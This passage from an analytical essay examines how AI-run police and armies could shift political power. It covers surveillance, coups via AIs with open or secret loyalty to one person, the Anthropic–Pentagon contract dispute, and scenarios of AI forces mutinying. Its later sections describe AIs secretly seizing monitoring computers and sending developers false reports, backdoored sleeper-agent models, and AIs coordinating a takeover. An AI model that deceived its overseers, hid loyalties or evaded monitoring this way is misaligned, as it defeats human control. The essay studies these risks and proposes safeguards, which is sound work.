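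A government might also want AI to investigate people as Stasi officers did, which takes more than one quick reading. About 66,000 human-level AIs could work as many hours as 280,000 staff. At the chips' listed speeds, running them would take about 3,300 H100s using Karnofsky's figure for the compute each AI needs, or 33,000 using Cotra's. This overstates the need for analysts, since the Stasi's employees included drivers, bodyguards and a guards regiment of about 11,000. A medium-sized country could afford even the larger number of chips.

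Collecting the conversations would be harder than analysing them. Stasi informers sat in kitchens, churches and bars, but a government today would have to get sound and text out of people's phones. It could order phone companies to hand over calls. Many messaging services encrypt messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them, so the government would have to ban those services or break into the phones. People who want privacy can also leave their phones at home. Still, large-scale collection has already happened. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, with the stated aim of a million calls an hour. Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services the next month, which it could not have done if the government had owned the data centres.

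The software would also raise false alarms. Suppose that 5,000 of the 50 million people are organising against the government, and that the software picks out 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 4,950 organisers and about 500,000 innocent people, so 99 in every 100 suspects would be innocent. The AI could shorten the list by studying the suspects more closely, but it might repeat its mistakes if it had only the same messages to work from. Face recognition does much better because a face either belongs to the wanted person or doesn't, and an officer can check in a few minutes. Whether somebody who complains about the president intends to act is a matter of judgement, and people often don't know their own intentions. Even a ruler willing to jail innocent people would need guards, cells and food for half a million prisoners, and the prisoners' families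 would have a new reason to join the organisers.

### Patrolling

Police in the United States now send drones to some emergency calls. According to CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a briefing for American police forces, a force usually keeps its drones at fixed sites around a town, often on rooftops. Staff listen to incoming calls and choose the ones where a view from above would help, then a pilot flies the drone to the scene and tells officers what its camera shows. Shortages of officers have encouraged this use of drones. In New Orleans the average response time rose from 51 minutes in 2019 to 146 minutes in 2023.

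Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist who spent twenty years as a police officer, ran the first randomised trial of drones as first responders in Montgomery County, Maryland. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* describes 652 flights between December 2025 and April 2026. Drones arrived a median of 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for patrols. In 19.5 per cent of flights the pilot decided that no officer needed to go. The Fresno Bee's *Calif. Police Department Expands Drone Program to Assist Officers* (2026) reports that police in Fresno, California, closed about the same share of 275 calls without sending anyone.

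So drones save officers a modest amount of work. Pilots ruled out sending an officer in about a fifth of the 652 flights, because nothing was happening at the scene or the suspect had gone. That is about 127 calls in five months, fewer than one a day in a county of about a million people, although more drones would presumably handle more calls.

People also fly most of these drones, but each flight needs fewer people than before. Montgomery County used to need an observer on the roof to keep the drone in sight. DroneXL (2026) reports that the county is switching to drones that launch from docks at six sites and fly without an observer. Police in Miami Beach are testing a system that automatically sends a drone to an officer who asks for backup during a traffic stop. By February 2026, over 1,000 American public safety agencies had permission to automate such flights, according to Beryl Lipton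 of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, though many of them have yet to start.

Robots that patrol on the ground are rarer and do less, though some are more autonomous. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, describes wheeled machines 1.88 metres tall that stand at junctions, copy the arm signals of traffic police and warn cyclists without helmets. From 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. they move between fixed positions without anyone steering them. Their maker, SUPCON, had put 15 of them in Hangzhou and nearly 50 in about eight cities by August 2026. It says the Hangzhou robots have issued more than 170,000 warnings since May, and that riding without a helmet and crossing stop lines fell by more than 40 per cent. Reuters couldn't verify this, and the city's police didn't comment.

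SUPCON also says the robots recognise violations with over 95 per cent accuracy. If as many as one warning in twenty was wrong, the robots wrongly warned about 8,500 people in Hangzhou. That hardly matters for warnings, but the same error rate would be intolerable in a machine that made arrests.

The newest model, described in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026), a report in Chinese state media, is a humanoid that walked set patrol routes around a sports centre. New York's police had less success with an earlier, simpler wheeled robot, which they began testing in the Times Square subway station in September 2023. It couldn't use the stairs and an officer had to accompany it, and they withdrew it after about five months. Patrols have their effect partly because people believe an officer could do something to them, and it is unclear how long a robot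 that can only talk would keep that effect once everyone knew its limits.

### Using force and making arrests

An arrest is one of the hardest jobs to give a robot. An officer has to approach somebody who may run or fight, restrain them without serious injury, handcuff them, search their pockets and get them into a vehicle. This takes strength, balance and sensitive hands at the same time, and no police force is known to have a machine that can do it. Human officers made all the arrests that followed face recognition in London.

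Machines can already hurt people, which is easier than detaining them. In 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman by sending a remotely operated robot with an explosive charge to where he was hiding. In 2022 Israel installed remotely operated guns overlooking a Palestinian refugee camp and a checkpoint in the West Bank. The guns could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, and used AI to track targets. A few such guns could clear a street with little risk to their operators, but they couldn't bring anyone in for questioning. A government that can only disperse or kill people has few good ways to respond to a crowd sitting quietly in a road.

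Some arrests may become unnecessary, because a modern state can punish people without touching them. Chinese courts keep blacklists that stop people who ignore judgments from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. In June 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou switched the pandemic health codes of more than 1,300 bank customers to red, which barred them from trains and public buildings. Many of these customers had planned to protest about their frozen savings. AI could run such controls on a whole population, freezing one person's money and another's door pass within seconds. But people or machines at stations and doors had to enforce the red codes, and the customers mostly complied. Some of them still protested in Zhengzhou a few weeks later, and the authorities disciplined five officials for misusing the codes.

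### Whether surveillance reduces protest

The best evidence that AI surveillance reduces unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 study by Martin Beraja and colleagues, matched local police forces' purchases of face-recognition systems with records of protests. Police bought more of these systems after unrest in their area. People protest more on fine days, so the study used the weather to test whether the purchases worked. Where police had bought more face recognition, good weather led to fewer protests than it did elsewhere. This method accounts for restless places buying more of the systems, but it is less able to rule out that the same police reduced protests by also hiring more officers or making more threats.

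Surveillance may create police work as well as save it. In a 2021 article, the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they received a digital surveillance system. Local governments then spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu's explanation is that a government has to keep everybody fairly content when it doesn't know who its enemies are, but can go after them and neglect the rest once it does. If that is right, better information leads, at least for a while, to more arrests, which are the part of police work that machines do worst.

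Surveillance can even provoke protest, according to a 2022 study of communist Poland by Anselm Hager and Krzysztof Krakowski. Communities with secret police officers among them held more protests than others, but committed less sabotage. Hager and Krakowski think that being spied on made people angry and gave them a reason to show openly which side they were on. The Polish and Chinese results are partly compatible, because surveillance destroys the secrecy that sabotage depends on, while protesters act in the open anyway. China's police could also identify individual marchers afterwards, which would have been much harder for the Polish police.

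China's camera network, the world's largest, did not prevent demonstrations against pandemic restrictions in several cities in November 2022. In the following days, police traced participants through their phones and called or visited them, and the protests stopped. The government also lifted most of the restrictions in December, so it is hard to tell whether the policing or the policy change did more to end the protests.

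### Knowing about dissent and stopping it

People who know they are being watched try to avoid it. During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, demonstrators wore masks, pointed lasers at cameras, paid cash for train tickets and sawed down lampposts they suspected of carrying sensors. Each of these tactics works against a particular sensor but can also make people stand out, because it is unusual to wear a mask and leave a phone at home on an ordinary day. Software that looks for such patterns would find them more easily than a human analyst could. But if half the city does the same thing, the pattern doesn't identify anyone. Evasion therefore works fairly well for a mass movement, though it protects a few dissidents poorly.

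A government doesn't need surveillance to identify people who refuse openly. In 1942 the pro-German government of occupied Norway ordered teachers to join a new Nazi-run union. Most of the country's roughly 12,000 teachers sent in signed letters refusing, so the government knew who they were and where they worked. It arrested about a thousand and sent some 500 of them to forced labour in the Arctic, but the others still wouldn't join, and it eventually gave up the plan. More cameras would have made no difference. With more police, the government might have ended the refusal by arresting all 12,000, but that would have left the country without teachers.

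The Stasi eventually had the same difficulty. It knew in advance about the demonstration in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, and the authorities assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen, but about 70,000 people marched. The commanders held back, partly because they doubted their own men, and the government fell within weeks. Commanders of an automated force would not have had that doubt, but they would still have needed a way to deal with 70,000 peaceful people other than shooting them or letting them pass.

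A ruler with obedient machines could probably do much of this policing with human help. Supporters would inform on their neighbours, and a modest number of human officers could make the arrests while AI did the watching and analysing. If surveillance let each officer do the work of three, a country of 50 million with serious resistance would need about 330,000 officers instead of a million, though the threefold saving is a guess. AIs in revolt would have a harder task. They might take over the cameras and files, but they would have few willing informers and no human officers, and they could expect hostility from nearly everyone. They would have to use robots to make arrests, or give up governing people and just keep them away from the places the AIs needed.

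## Who commands a force without human soldiers

In October 1989, commanders in Leipzig held back from using force against protesters partly because they doubted their men would obey. Rulers have always faced that doubt, and obedient AIs would remove it. A general who wanted to seize power, or a president who wanted to keep it after losing an election, would no longer need thousands of people to go along. If the AIs do what they are told, the danger comes from whoever gives the orders.

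### Why rulers have needed willing soldiers

Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that a coup works like a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what the others do. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. An officer who learns that a coup has begun wants to be on the winning side, since the losers may go to prison or be shot, so he tries to guess what other officers will do while they try to guess what he will do. According to War on the Rocks, most of the officers Singh interviewed told him that their politics had little to do with their choice. They thought of themselves and their soldiers, and backed whoever looked more likely to win.

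This explains why plotters rush to capture the radio station, where they can announce that they have already won. It also explains why coups are rarely bloody, since officers don't want their soldiers to die for a lost cause. Political scientist Beth Rabinowitz thinks the theory overstates the importance of broadcasting. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, she points out that the Turkish plotters of 2016 took over the state broadcaster and still failed. She also suggests that a message may convince soldiers only if they already think the government is illegitimate.

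In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the head of the KGB and other senior officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The top officers supported them. But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, and thousands of people gathered to protect him at the parliament building. The plotters wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the building, but the unit's officers refused. The same unit had obeyed a similar order seven months earlier, when it stormed the television tower in Vilnius in an operation that killed 14 civilians. But its officers had since seen Gorbachev deny responsibility for Vilnius, and the plotters seemed unlikely to win.

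Soldiers and police can also decide whether a mass protest succeeds. In October 2000 several hundred thousand people came to Belgrade after the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević refused to accept his election defeat. The night before, the commander of a special police unit had promised the opposition that his men would not attack. Police fired tear gas, but most then stood aside. Erica Chenoweth, who studies protest movements, has quoted a policeman who ignored an order to shoot because he knew his children would be in the crowd.

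Other troops have fired on civilians. In November 1991 Indonesian soldiers shot at a peaceful funeral procession in Dili, the capital of occupied East Timor, and killed more than 200 people. The soldiers were far from home, and most did not share their victims' religion or language. Their obedience gave Indonesia control of the street that day, but a British film-maker recorded the massacre, and the outrage abroad helped the independence movement, which won a referendum eight years later.

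### How much defection matters

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns achieved their aims 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Security forces defected on a large scale in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and about 32 per cent of the successful violent ones.

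The article also reports that defections make a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed, but this figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. For a campaign with a 50 per cent chance of success without defections, multiplying the odds by 46 would raise that chance to about 98 per cent. The estimate comes from only 94 campaigns, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

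Protesters' success might also partly cause defections. If officers join whichever side is winning, as they told Singh, then some armies defected because the protesters had nearly won already. Stephan and Chenoweth accept that their data can't establish causation, since each campaign appears only once, at its peak. They also found no significant evidence that nonviolent methods made defections more likely. Governments that crush a movement early may keep it out of the records, which would make protest look more successful than it is.

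Crabtree and Holbein (2026) found that some results in the book that grew out of the article were misreported in its favour, and that others changed when the statistical analysis was modestly and reasonably altered. Alexei Anisin had earlier questioned how the dataset compares violent and nonviolent campaigns. Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021) replied in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, treating his critique as useful for understanding the approach's strengths and weaknesses. These disputes are mostly about whether peaceful protest works better than violence, not whether a ruler depends on soldiers' obedience. The case histories give fairly good reasons to think that rulers do depend on it.

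If every nonviolent campaign that won with the help of defections had failed instead, the success rate would have fallen from 53 per cent to about 25 per cent. This is a rough estimate of how protesters would fare against a force that never defected, and it is probably too pessimistic, because some of those campaigns would have won anyway. Nearly half of the successful campaigns won without large defections, through strikes, negotiation or officials changing sides. But some of the governments that faced those campaigns may have given way because they feared that their troops would defect, and a government with machine soldiers would not have that fear.

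### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how a small group might exploit this. They note that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI could replace these people with systems whose loyalty the leader doesn't have to earn. They then describe three factors that could give one person or a few people control of such systems.

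*Singular loyalty* is the simplest, because it can be official policy. A head of state is often also the commander-in-chief, and so has a respectable reason to ask for machines that follow his orders. In one of their scenarios, an army under threat buys robots trained to obey both the law and the president. Nobody specifies which comes first when they conflict, because the army is in a hurry and the question seems theoretical. Later, the president gives an illegal order and the robots carry it out. This could happen even if no one was planning a coup when the army bought the robots.

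A *secret loyalty* is an AI's hidden allegiance to someone outside the chain of command, most likely the head of an AI company. He could replace his engineers with AIs that obey him, then order them to build a successor that appears normal but serves him. That successor would build the next one in the same way. Eventually the army would buy weapons that run on the company's AI, and he could tell the AIs in those weapons that they work for him. This would be very hard at present because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might reveal the plan. Once AIs do that work, he could keep the plan secret from everyone else.

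In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues built a crude example of hidden behaviour by training language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Inserting flaws in response to a date is much simpler than planning to seize a country, but the experiment shows that a model can behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

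*Exclusive access* means that a few people have much more capable AI than everyone else. They might use it to plan a coup, break into military computers or design weapons. The most powerful models may never go on sale, and executives or officials could demand versions without safety restrictions. Davidson and his co-authors assume here that AI surpasses the best human experts, so this part of the argument is weaker for human-level AI. Ten thousand human-level planners would still be useful to a plotter, mainly because none of them would leak the plot, but rival groups could have planners just as good.

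Each of these makes the others easier. Engineers who openly obey one executive can build secret loyalty into the next system, and someone with exclusive access to the best AI can hide that loyalty from auditors who have weaker AI. The paper also notes that a dictator could later replace the people who helped him with AI. Rulers today have to keep paying their generals and police chiefs, which gives those allies some power over them.

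### How much of the army would have to be machines

A coup does not require an automated army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. Three battalions might contain 2,000 soldiers, or 1 per cent of an army of 200,000. If machines could replace those battalions for a few days, a plotter would need mechanics and a supply chain only briefly, which removes one of the main weaknesses of today's robots.

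Whether the other 99 per cent stay out is a coordination problem of the kind Singh describes, and machines could change the outcome by moving first. Suppose that officers differ in how much of the army must join a coup before they will follow. The boldest follow once 10 per cent has joined, the most cautious wait for 90 per cent, and the rest are spread evenly in between. If machines make up 9 per cent of the army and all join, no officer follows. If they make up 11 per cent, the boldest officers follow, which brings in officers who are slightly more cautious, and so on until the whole army has joined.

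Real thresholds are unknown, and officers loyal to the government would be trying to start a movement in the other direction. But the example suggests that the dangerous share could be well below half, and that the machines' location matters a great deal, because a thousand robots around the parliament would impress undecided officers more than ten thousand on a distant border.

The coup methods Forethought describes need different amounts of automation. The table's last column gives a judgement for human-level AI, which is less capable than the AI Forethought has in mind.

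| Route | Machines the army must already have | Could human-level AI be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines openly obey one leader | A few battalions' worth in the right place, if human units stay out | Yes |
| Machines secretly obey an outsider | The same number, all with the hidden loyalty | Probably, if auditors are weak |
| A plotter hacks the machines | Enough with the same security flaw, though disabling others also helps | Doubtful without a large lead in hacking |
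| A plotter builds a private force | None | Perhaps with cheap drones, hardly with ground robots |
| A traditional coup with AI advice | None | It would help, but human soldiers must still join |

The supplier's market share limits how much of the force a secret loyalty can control. If machines make up half of the army and one company's AI runs 40 per cent of them, that company controls a fifth of the force. This would be more than enough in the threshold example, but in practice the human half would still be armed, and the other suppliers' machines might fight back.

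Small drones are so cheap that building a private force looks easier for human-level AI than the slow growth of robot production would suggest. At $500 each, 10,000 drones cost $5 million. They could kill a cabinet, but they couldn't occupy or run a ministry, and the plotter would still need the surviving army to accept him.

Holding a country takes far more force than seizing its capital, so a usurper with 2,000 machines would rely on existing police, civil servants and workers to carry on as before. They often do after a coup, especially if they believe it has succeeded. If they refused, as Norway's teachers did in 1942, he would have to bargain or get many more machines.

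### Mass armies and the vote

Some historians and social scientists think that ordinary people gained political rights partly because rulers needed them as soldiers. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in 1954 that societies become more equal when a larger share of their people take part in war. On this reasoning, a government that needs millions of riflemen has to offer something to millions of families, whereas a king who relies on knights has to please only a few thousand people. If that is right, replacing the riflemen with machines could weaken the families' position even if no one attempts a coup.

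Britain in 1918 is one of the clearest cases of a country linking the vote to military service. That year Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, to men aged 19 or over who had served in the First World War, and to most women over 30. The electorate grew from under 8 million to about 21 million. The same law took the vote away from conscientious objectors for five years. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men to fight in Vietnam, after a long campaign under the slogan "old enough to fight, old enough to vote".

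Taxes provide further evidence. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared countries over two centuries and found that countries that mobilised mass armies in the First World War raised taxes on the rich much more than others did. They think governments that conscripted the sons of the poor had to make the rich share the burden. With Massimiliano Onorato, they linked the size of armies to technology. Railways made it possible to move and feed millions of men, and more accurate weapons later made such armies less useful. On this account, the mass army lasted only about a century, and automation would continue a decline that is already well under way.

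The link between armies and rights is loose, however. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 and Norway in 1913, without a great war or asking them to fight. Prussia conscripted its men for a century while its voting system gave the rich far more weight than the poor. North Korea has nearly 5 per cent of its people in active service and allows them no political power. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue instead that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. Soldiers matter in that explanation too, since a revolution is more frightening when the army might join it.

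People also kept the vote when mass armies shrank. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and both remained democracies. But their volunteer soldiers are still citizens with families and opinions, so these cases don't show what happens when almost nobody in the force is a citizen. Bahrain is a slightly closer case. Its ruling family is Sunni, most of its citizens are Shia, and it recruits many of its police and soldiers from Sunni communities abroad. They stayed loyal during the mass protests of 2011, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to support the government. One small monarchy with a powerful neighbour is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that a ruler is safer when soldiers and police have few ties to the protesters they face.

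Citizens' loss of military bargaining power is a plausible long-term danger, though nobody can say how large. They would keep other sources of power, including work, taxes, courts and elections, for as long as the government needed or respected those.

### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Shulman wants machines that would refuse illegal orders and illegal reprogramming. They should be compared with human soldiers, who often obey orders they should refuse. In March 1968 American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. A few refused to take part, and a helicopter pilot landed between the troops and some of the villagers. But many obeyed, although the law already required them to refuse obviously criminal orders. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, 26 of 40 people kept giving apparently dangerous electric shocks because a scientist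 told them to, though some may have guessed that the shocks weren't real.

An AI might do better than that on average and still be easier to misuse, because its copies all decide alike. Suppose a coup needs ten units to obey, and each human commander has a 30 per cent chance of refusing. If the commanders decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 per cent. If ten machine units instead run copies of one AI that has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, they all obey or all refuse together, so the chance that all ten obey is 10 per cent, more than three times as high, even though the AI is three times as likely to refuse as a human commander.

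Human commanders don't decide independently either, since they watch each other, so the real difference would be smaller. But a plotter or an enemy with a copy of the AI could privately test a thousand justifications on it until one worked. A general who tried even twenty on his colonels would probably soon be arrested. Forethought suggests that AIs should alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup, which would make such tests risky unless the plotter could run his copy on a computer with no outside connection.

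Wrongly refusing lawful orders is just as serious an error. An army gives an enormous number of lawful orders for every order to overthrow the government. An error rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 wrongful refusals per million lawful orders, possibly in the middle of a battle. An enemy could cause more refusals by feeding the machines false evidence that their orders were illegal. Commanders would soon demand machines that obeyed every order.

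A shorter list of forbidden acts would cause fewer mistakes. Davidson and his co-authors propose, for example, that AI weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising. This rule is much easier to check than "obey the law", but robots could still block the roads to parliament without firing. A country that had replaced most of its police and soldiers with machines would also have few humans left to deal with an uprising, so the rule gives less protection against a coup as a country automates more of its forces.

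A constitutional crisis is even harder, because if a president and a supreme court each say the other is acting illegally, an AI that follows the law has to decide whom to believe. Human soldiers have faced this choice too, but they could disagree with each other, which often pushed the politicians to negotiate. The AIs in a uniform force would all choose the same side, which would settle the dispute immediately in that side's favor.

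Protection against reprogramming raises a similar difficulty. The simplest design would require several authorities to approve any change. That would stop a president from reprogramming the force alone, but it would also delay an urgent repair if an enemy had found a way to make every copy shoot at its own side. The rule for emergencies would need the most care, since a usurper would claim there was one.

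### Dividing control

A country could make sure that no one person commands enough machines, instead of relying on the machines' judgement. Bostrom and Shulman propose that several parties jointly supervise how such AI is built and trained, so that none of them can secretly make it loyal to itself. In a democracy these parties might be the government, the opposition and the courts. They would need to understand what they were supervising, and a ruler who had already captured the courts would control two of the three parties.

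Forethought suggests two ways of dividing command once the machines are in service. One is to have each junior officer control a small group of machines, so that a general would still have to persuade human subordinates. The other is to require several people to approve any order to a large group of machines, possibly with a court able to veto it. The first option recreates Singh's coordination game with far fewer players. If the 30 per cent chance of refusal were right, even ten independent commanders would be a strong check. But ten people are far easier to bribe or threaten than ten thousand, and a president who appoints the ten can look for people who won't refuse.

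Requiring several approvals works better for slow decisions than for fast ones. A committee can approve moving a division into the capital, but it can't approve each shot at an incoming missile. The machines would therefore need standing permission to defend themselves, and a plotter would try to stretch that permission. An enemy could also paralyse the army by killing the approvers. And the requirement may constrain only subordinates. Two officers must act together to launch an American nuclear missile, which protects against a rogue officer, but the president can order the launch alone.

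Buying from several suppliers would reduce the damage that one company's hidden loyalty could do. This fails if the suppliers all build on the same underlying AI, so Forethought wants the AI to come from different developers too. Using several suppliers would mean the army needs more kinds of spare parts, and the machines might not work well together.

An army can have an AI system audited for hidden loyalties before buying it. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This suggests that audits are more likely to work for a government that can demand full access than for one that buys a finished product from a secretive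 company. However, the objective was fairly harmless, and nobody had worked hard to hide it. With human-level AI, auditors could at least use tools as capable as the system they were examining.

Forethought proposes a last-resort remote off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation. It would be valuable if the AI were secretly loyal to someone. If the force is openly loyal to the leader, the switch helps only if someone else holds it, and that person can then disarm the country. A foreign intelligence service would also have a strong motive to steal it.

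A leader who means to take power will try to remove all these protections first. Davidson and his co-authors reply that many would-be usurpers may be opportunists who act only when they see an easy opening. They also argue that one person can't easily remove some of the protections, because other powerful people would lose by it and could resist. For example, they say a government can't alter a supplier's terms of service by itself, a claim the United States government tested in 2026.

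### American rules and the Anthropic dispute

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban the weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when the military need is urgent, and Forethought expects armies to take fewer precautions in those circumstances.

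The directive's reach depends on its definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the definitions need an update. A sharper definition would help with accidents and unlawful killing. But the directive barely addresses coups, because its test is whether a human exercises judgement, and a human who orders robots to surround the legislature meets that test.

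The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could concentrate control further. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes its purpose as combining and improving the military's drone operations. That makes sense for fighting a war, but if it also put one headquarters in charge of most of the machines, a plotter would have fewer commanders to win over. The command's exact powers aren't settled, and operators in the individual services may keep control of their own drones.

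AI developers have set their own limits but have tended to loosen them. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. Anthropic also relaxed its terms for national security customers. It kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises.

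Those two prohibitions led to a dispute with the Pentagon. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording, and the company refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Anthropic's AI model Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

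Anthropic said that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations. The courts have so far disagreed with each other. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

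On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would let the government punish companies for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

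The Pentagon has found other suppliers, whatever the courts decide. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The department had ordered the move to be finished within 180 days, a deadline that passed at the start of September. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* on 11 September that the move was still under way.

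Davidson and his co-authors were right that the government couldn't rewrite the contract alone, but it could leave and penalise the company. Having several suppliers protects an army against one company's secret loyalty, but it also lets a government drop any company that refuses its demands. A supplier's refusal would be a stronger check if its competitors refused the same things, or if the legislature wrote the limits into law. Currently, under "any lawful use", officials who answer to the president make the first judgement of what is lawful. Shulman wants machines that can judge their commanders' orders unlawful, while the Pentagon has treated a supplier's much narrower limits as a security risk.

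## Whether AI forces could turn on humans and win

In a mutiny, an automated force would obey no one, so arguments about who should command it would not apply. To win, the AIs would have to want to act together, trust each other enough to do so, keep themselves running without willing human workers, and survive whatever people did in response.

### An order that the machines ignore

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Carl Shulman described how rivalry between governments could lead to a mutiny. None of the great powers wants AI to overthrow it, but they don't trust each other to hold back, and a country without robot factories would be helpless against one that had them. A government that is a year or two ahead can put off building a robot army. When its rivals get close, its automated factories quickly produce one, which later disobeys an order.

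In Shulman's account, people would have lost control some time earlier without noticing. Developers train AIs, monitor them and look for signs of deception using programs that run on computers. AIs that secretly took over those computers could send the developers good reports while people went on building robots. Patel compared this with a trick that Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described in 1984. Thompson had altered a compiler, the program that turns human-written code into something a computer can run, so that it added a backdoor to the login program. The compiler also made the same alteration to each new version of itself, so nobody could find it by reading the code.

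Shulman assumes that AIs have become much more capable than people and that the build-up of robots may take only months. Human-level AIs would be less likely to take over every important computer unnoticed, and a country that automated its forces over ten or twenty years would have longer to see that something was wrong. But the mutiny itself doesn't require superior intelligence. In 1250 the Mamluks, slave soldiers whom Egypt's sultans had bought as boys and trained as cavalry, killed the sultan and took over the country. They were a tiny minority and no cleverer than other Egyptians, but they were the best soldiers in the country, and they ruled it until 1517 while the rest of the population kept growing the food.

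### What a large population could do about it

Suppose a country of 50 million people has 400,000 soldiers and police, and replaces 90 per cent of them with machines that are about as good at fighting. If the machines mutinied, 360,000 of them would face 40,000 people. Under Lanchester's square law, the machines would win with only about 2,000 losses. To fight them to a draw, the human side would need another 320,000 soldiers, less than 1 per cent of the population. If each machine were ten times as good as a person, a draw would take about 1.1 million more soldiers, or 2.2 per cent of the population, roughly the share of Ukrainians now in active service. If each were 100 times as good, it would take about 7 per cent.

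So numbers could still decide the war if people had time to form an army. American infantry recruits train for about five months, and an army also needs officers, vehicles, artillery and shells. The machines would start with most of the depots, airfields and armoured vehicles, and could spend those five months capturing the rest. Civilians who fought before they were ready would arrive in small groups, which greatly reduces their strength under the square law. The outcome would depend on how many people a country could arm, train and gather before the machines stopped it, and after a surprise mutiny that might be very few. Ukraine mobilised fast in 2022, but it already had an army and many veterans, and foreign governments were willing to send weapons.

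Patel objected that poorly armed guerrillas had beaten American forces in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Shulman replied that in both wars the Americans could destroy any fixed position, but failed to suppress the remaining fighters because of legal, ethical and reputational limits on how they treated people. AIs might not observe such limits, he said, and could watch everyone through phone cameras and microphones. He concluded that an insurgency against them would not work.

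This seems too confident about human-level machines. The Soviet Union observed few such limits in Afghanistan in the 1980s, in a war that killed roughly a million Afghans, but it also withdrew without defeating the guerrillas. Police robots are much better at watching people than at arresting them. But AIs that wanted nothing from people wouldn't have to govern them, and could just kill anyone who came near their power stations. So what guerrillas could achieve would depend heavily on how much human labour the machines needed.

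### Whether the AIs would trust each other

Several readers of Cold Takes asked why AIs built by different companies for different purposes would all want the same thing. If an AI's goals conflict with people's, they may well conflict with other AIs' goals too. One reader answered that the AIs wouldn't need identical goals. Human factions with little in common form alliances when each expects to gain, and AIs might do the same. Karnofsky agreed, and said he would feel "extremely nervous" if the main protection against catastrophe was that AIs able to defeat humanity together would fail to team up.

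An alliance also needs trust. The reader who imagined a human overseer posing as an AI objected more generally that arguments that AIs would be unusually good at cooperating tend to assume they can inspect each other's code. It's unclear why AIs with different owners would be transparent to each other, while every owner has a strong reason to inspect its own AIs. Any method that lets one AI check another's intentions would also help people check them, so if AIs could easily trust each other, people could probably catch them plotting.

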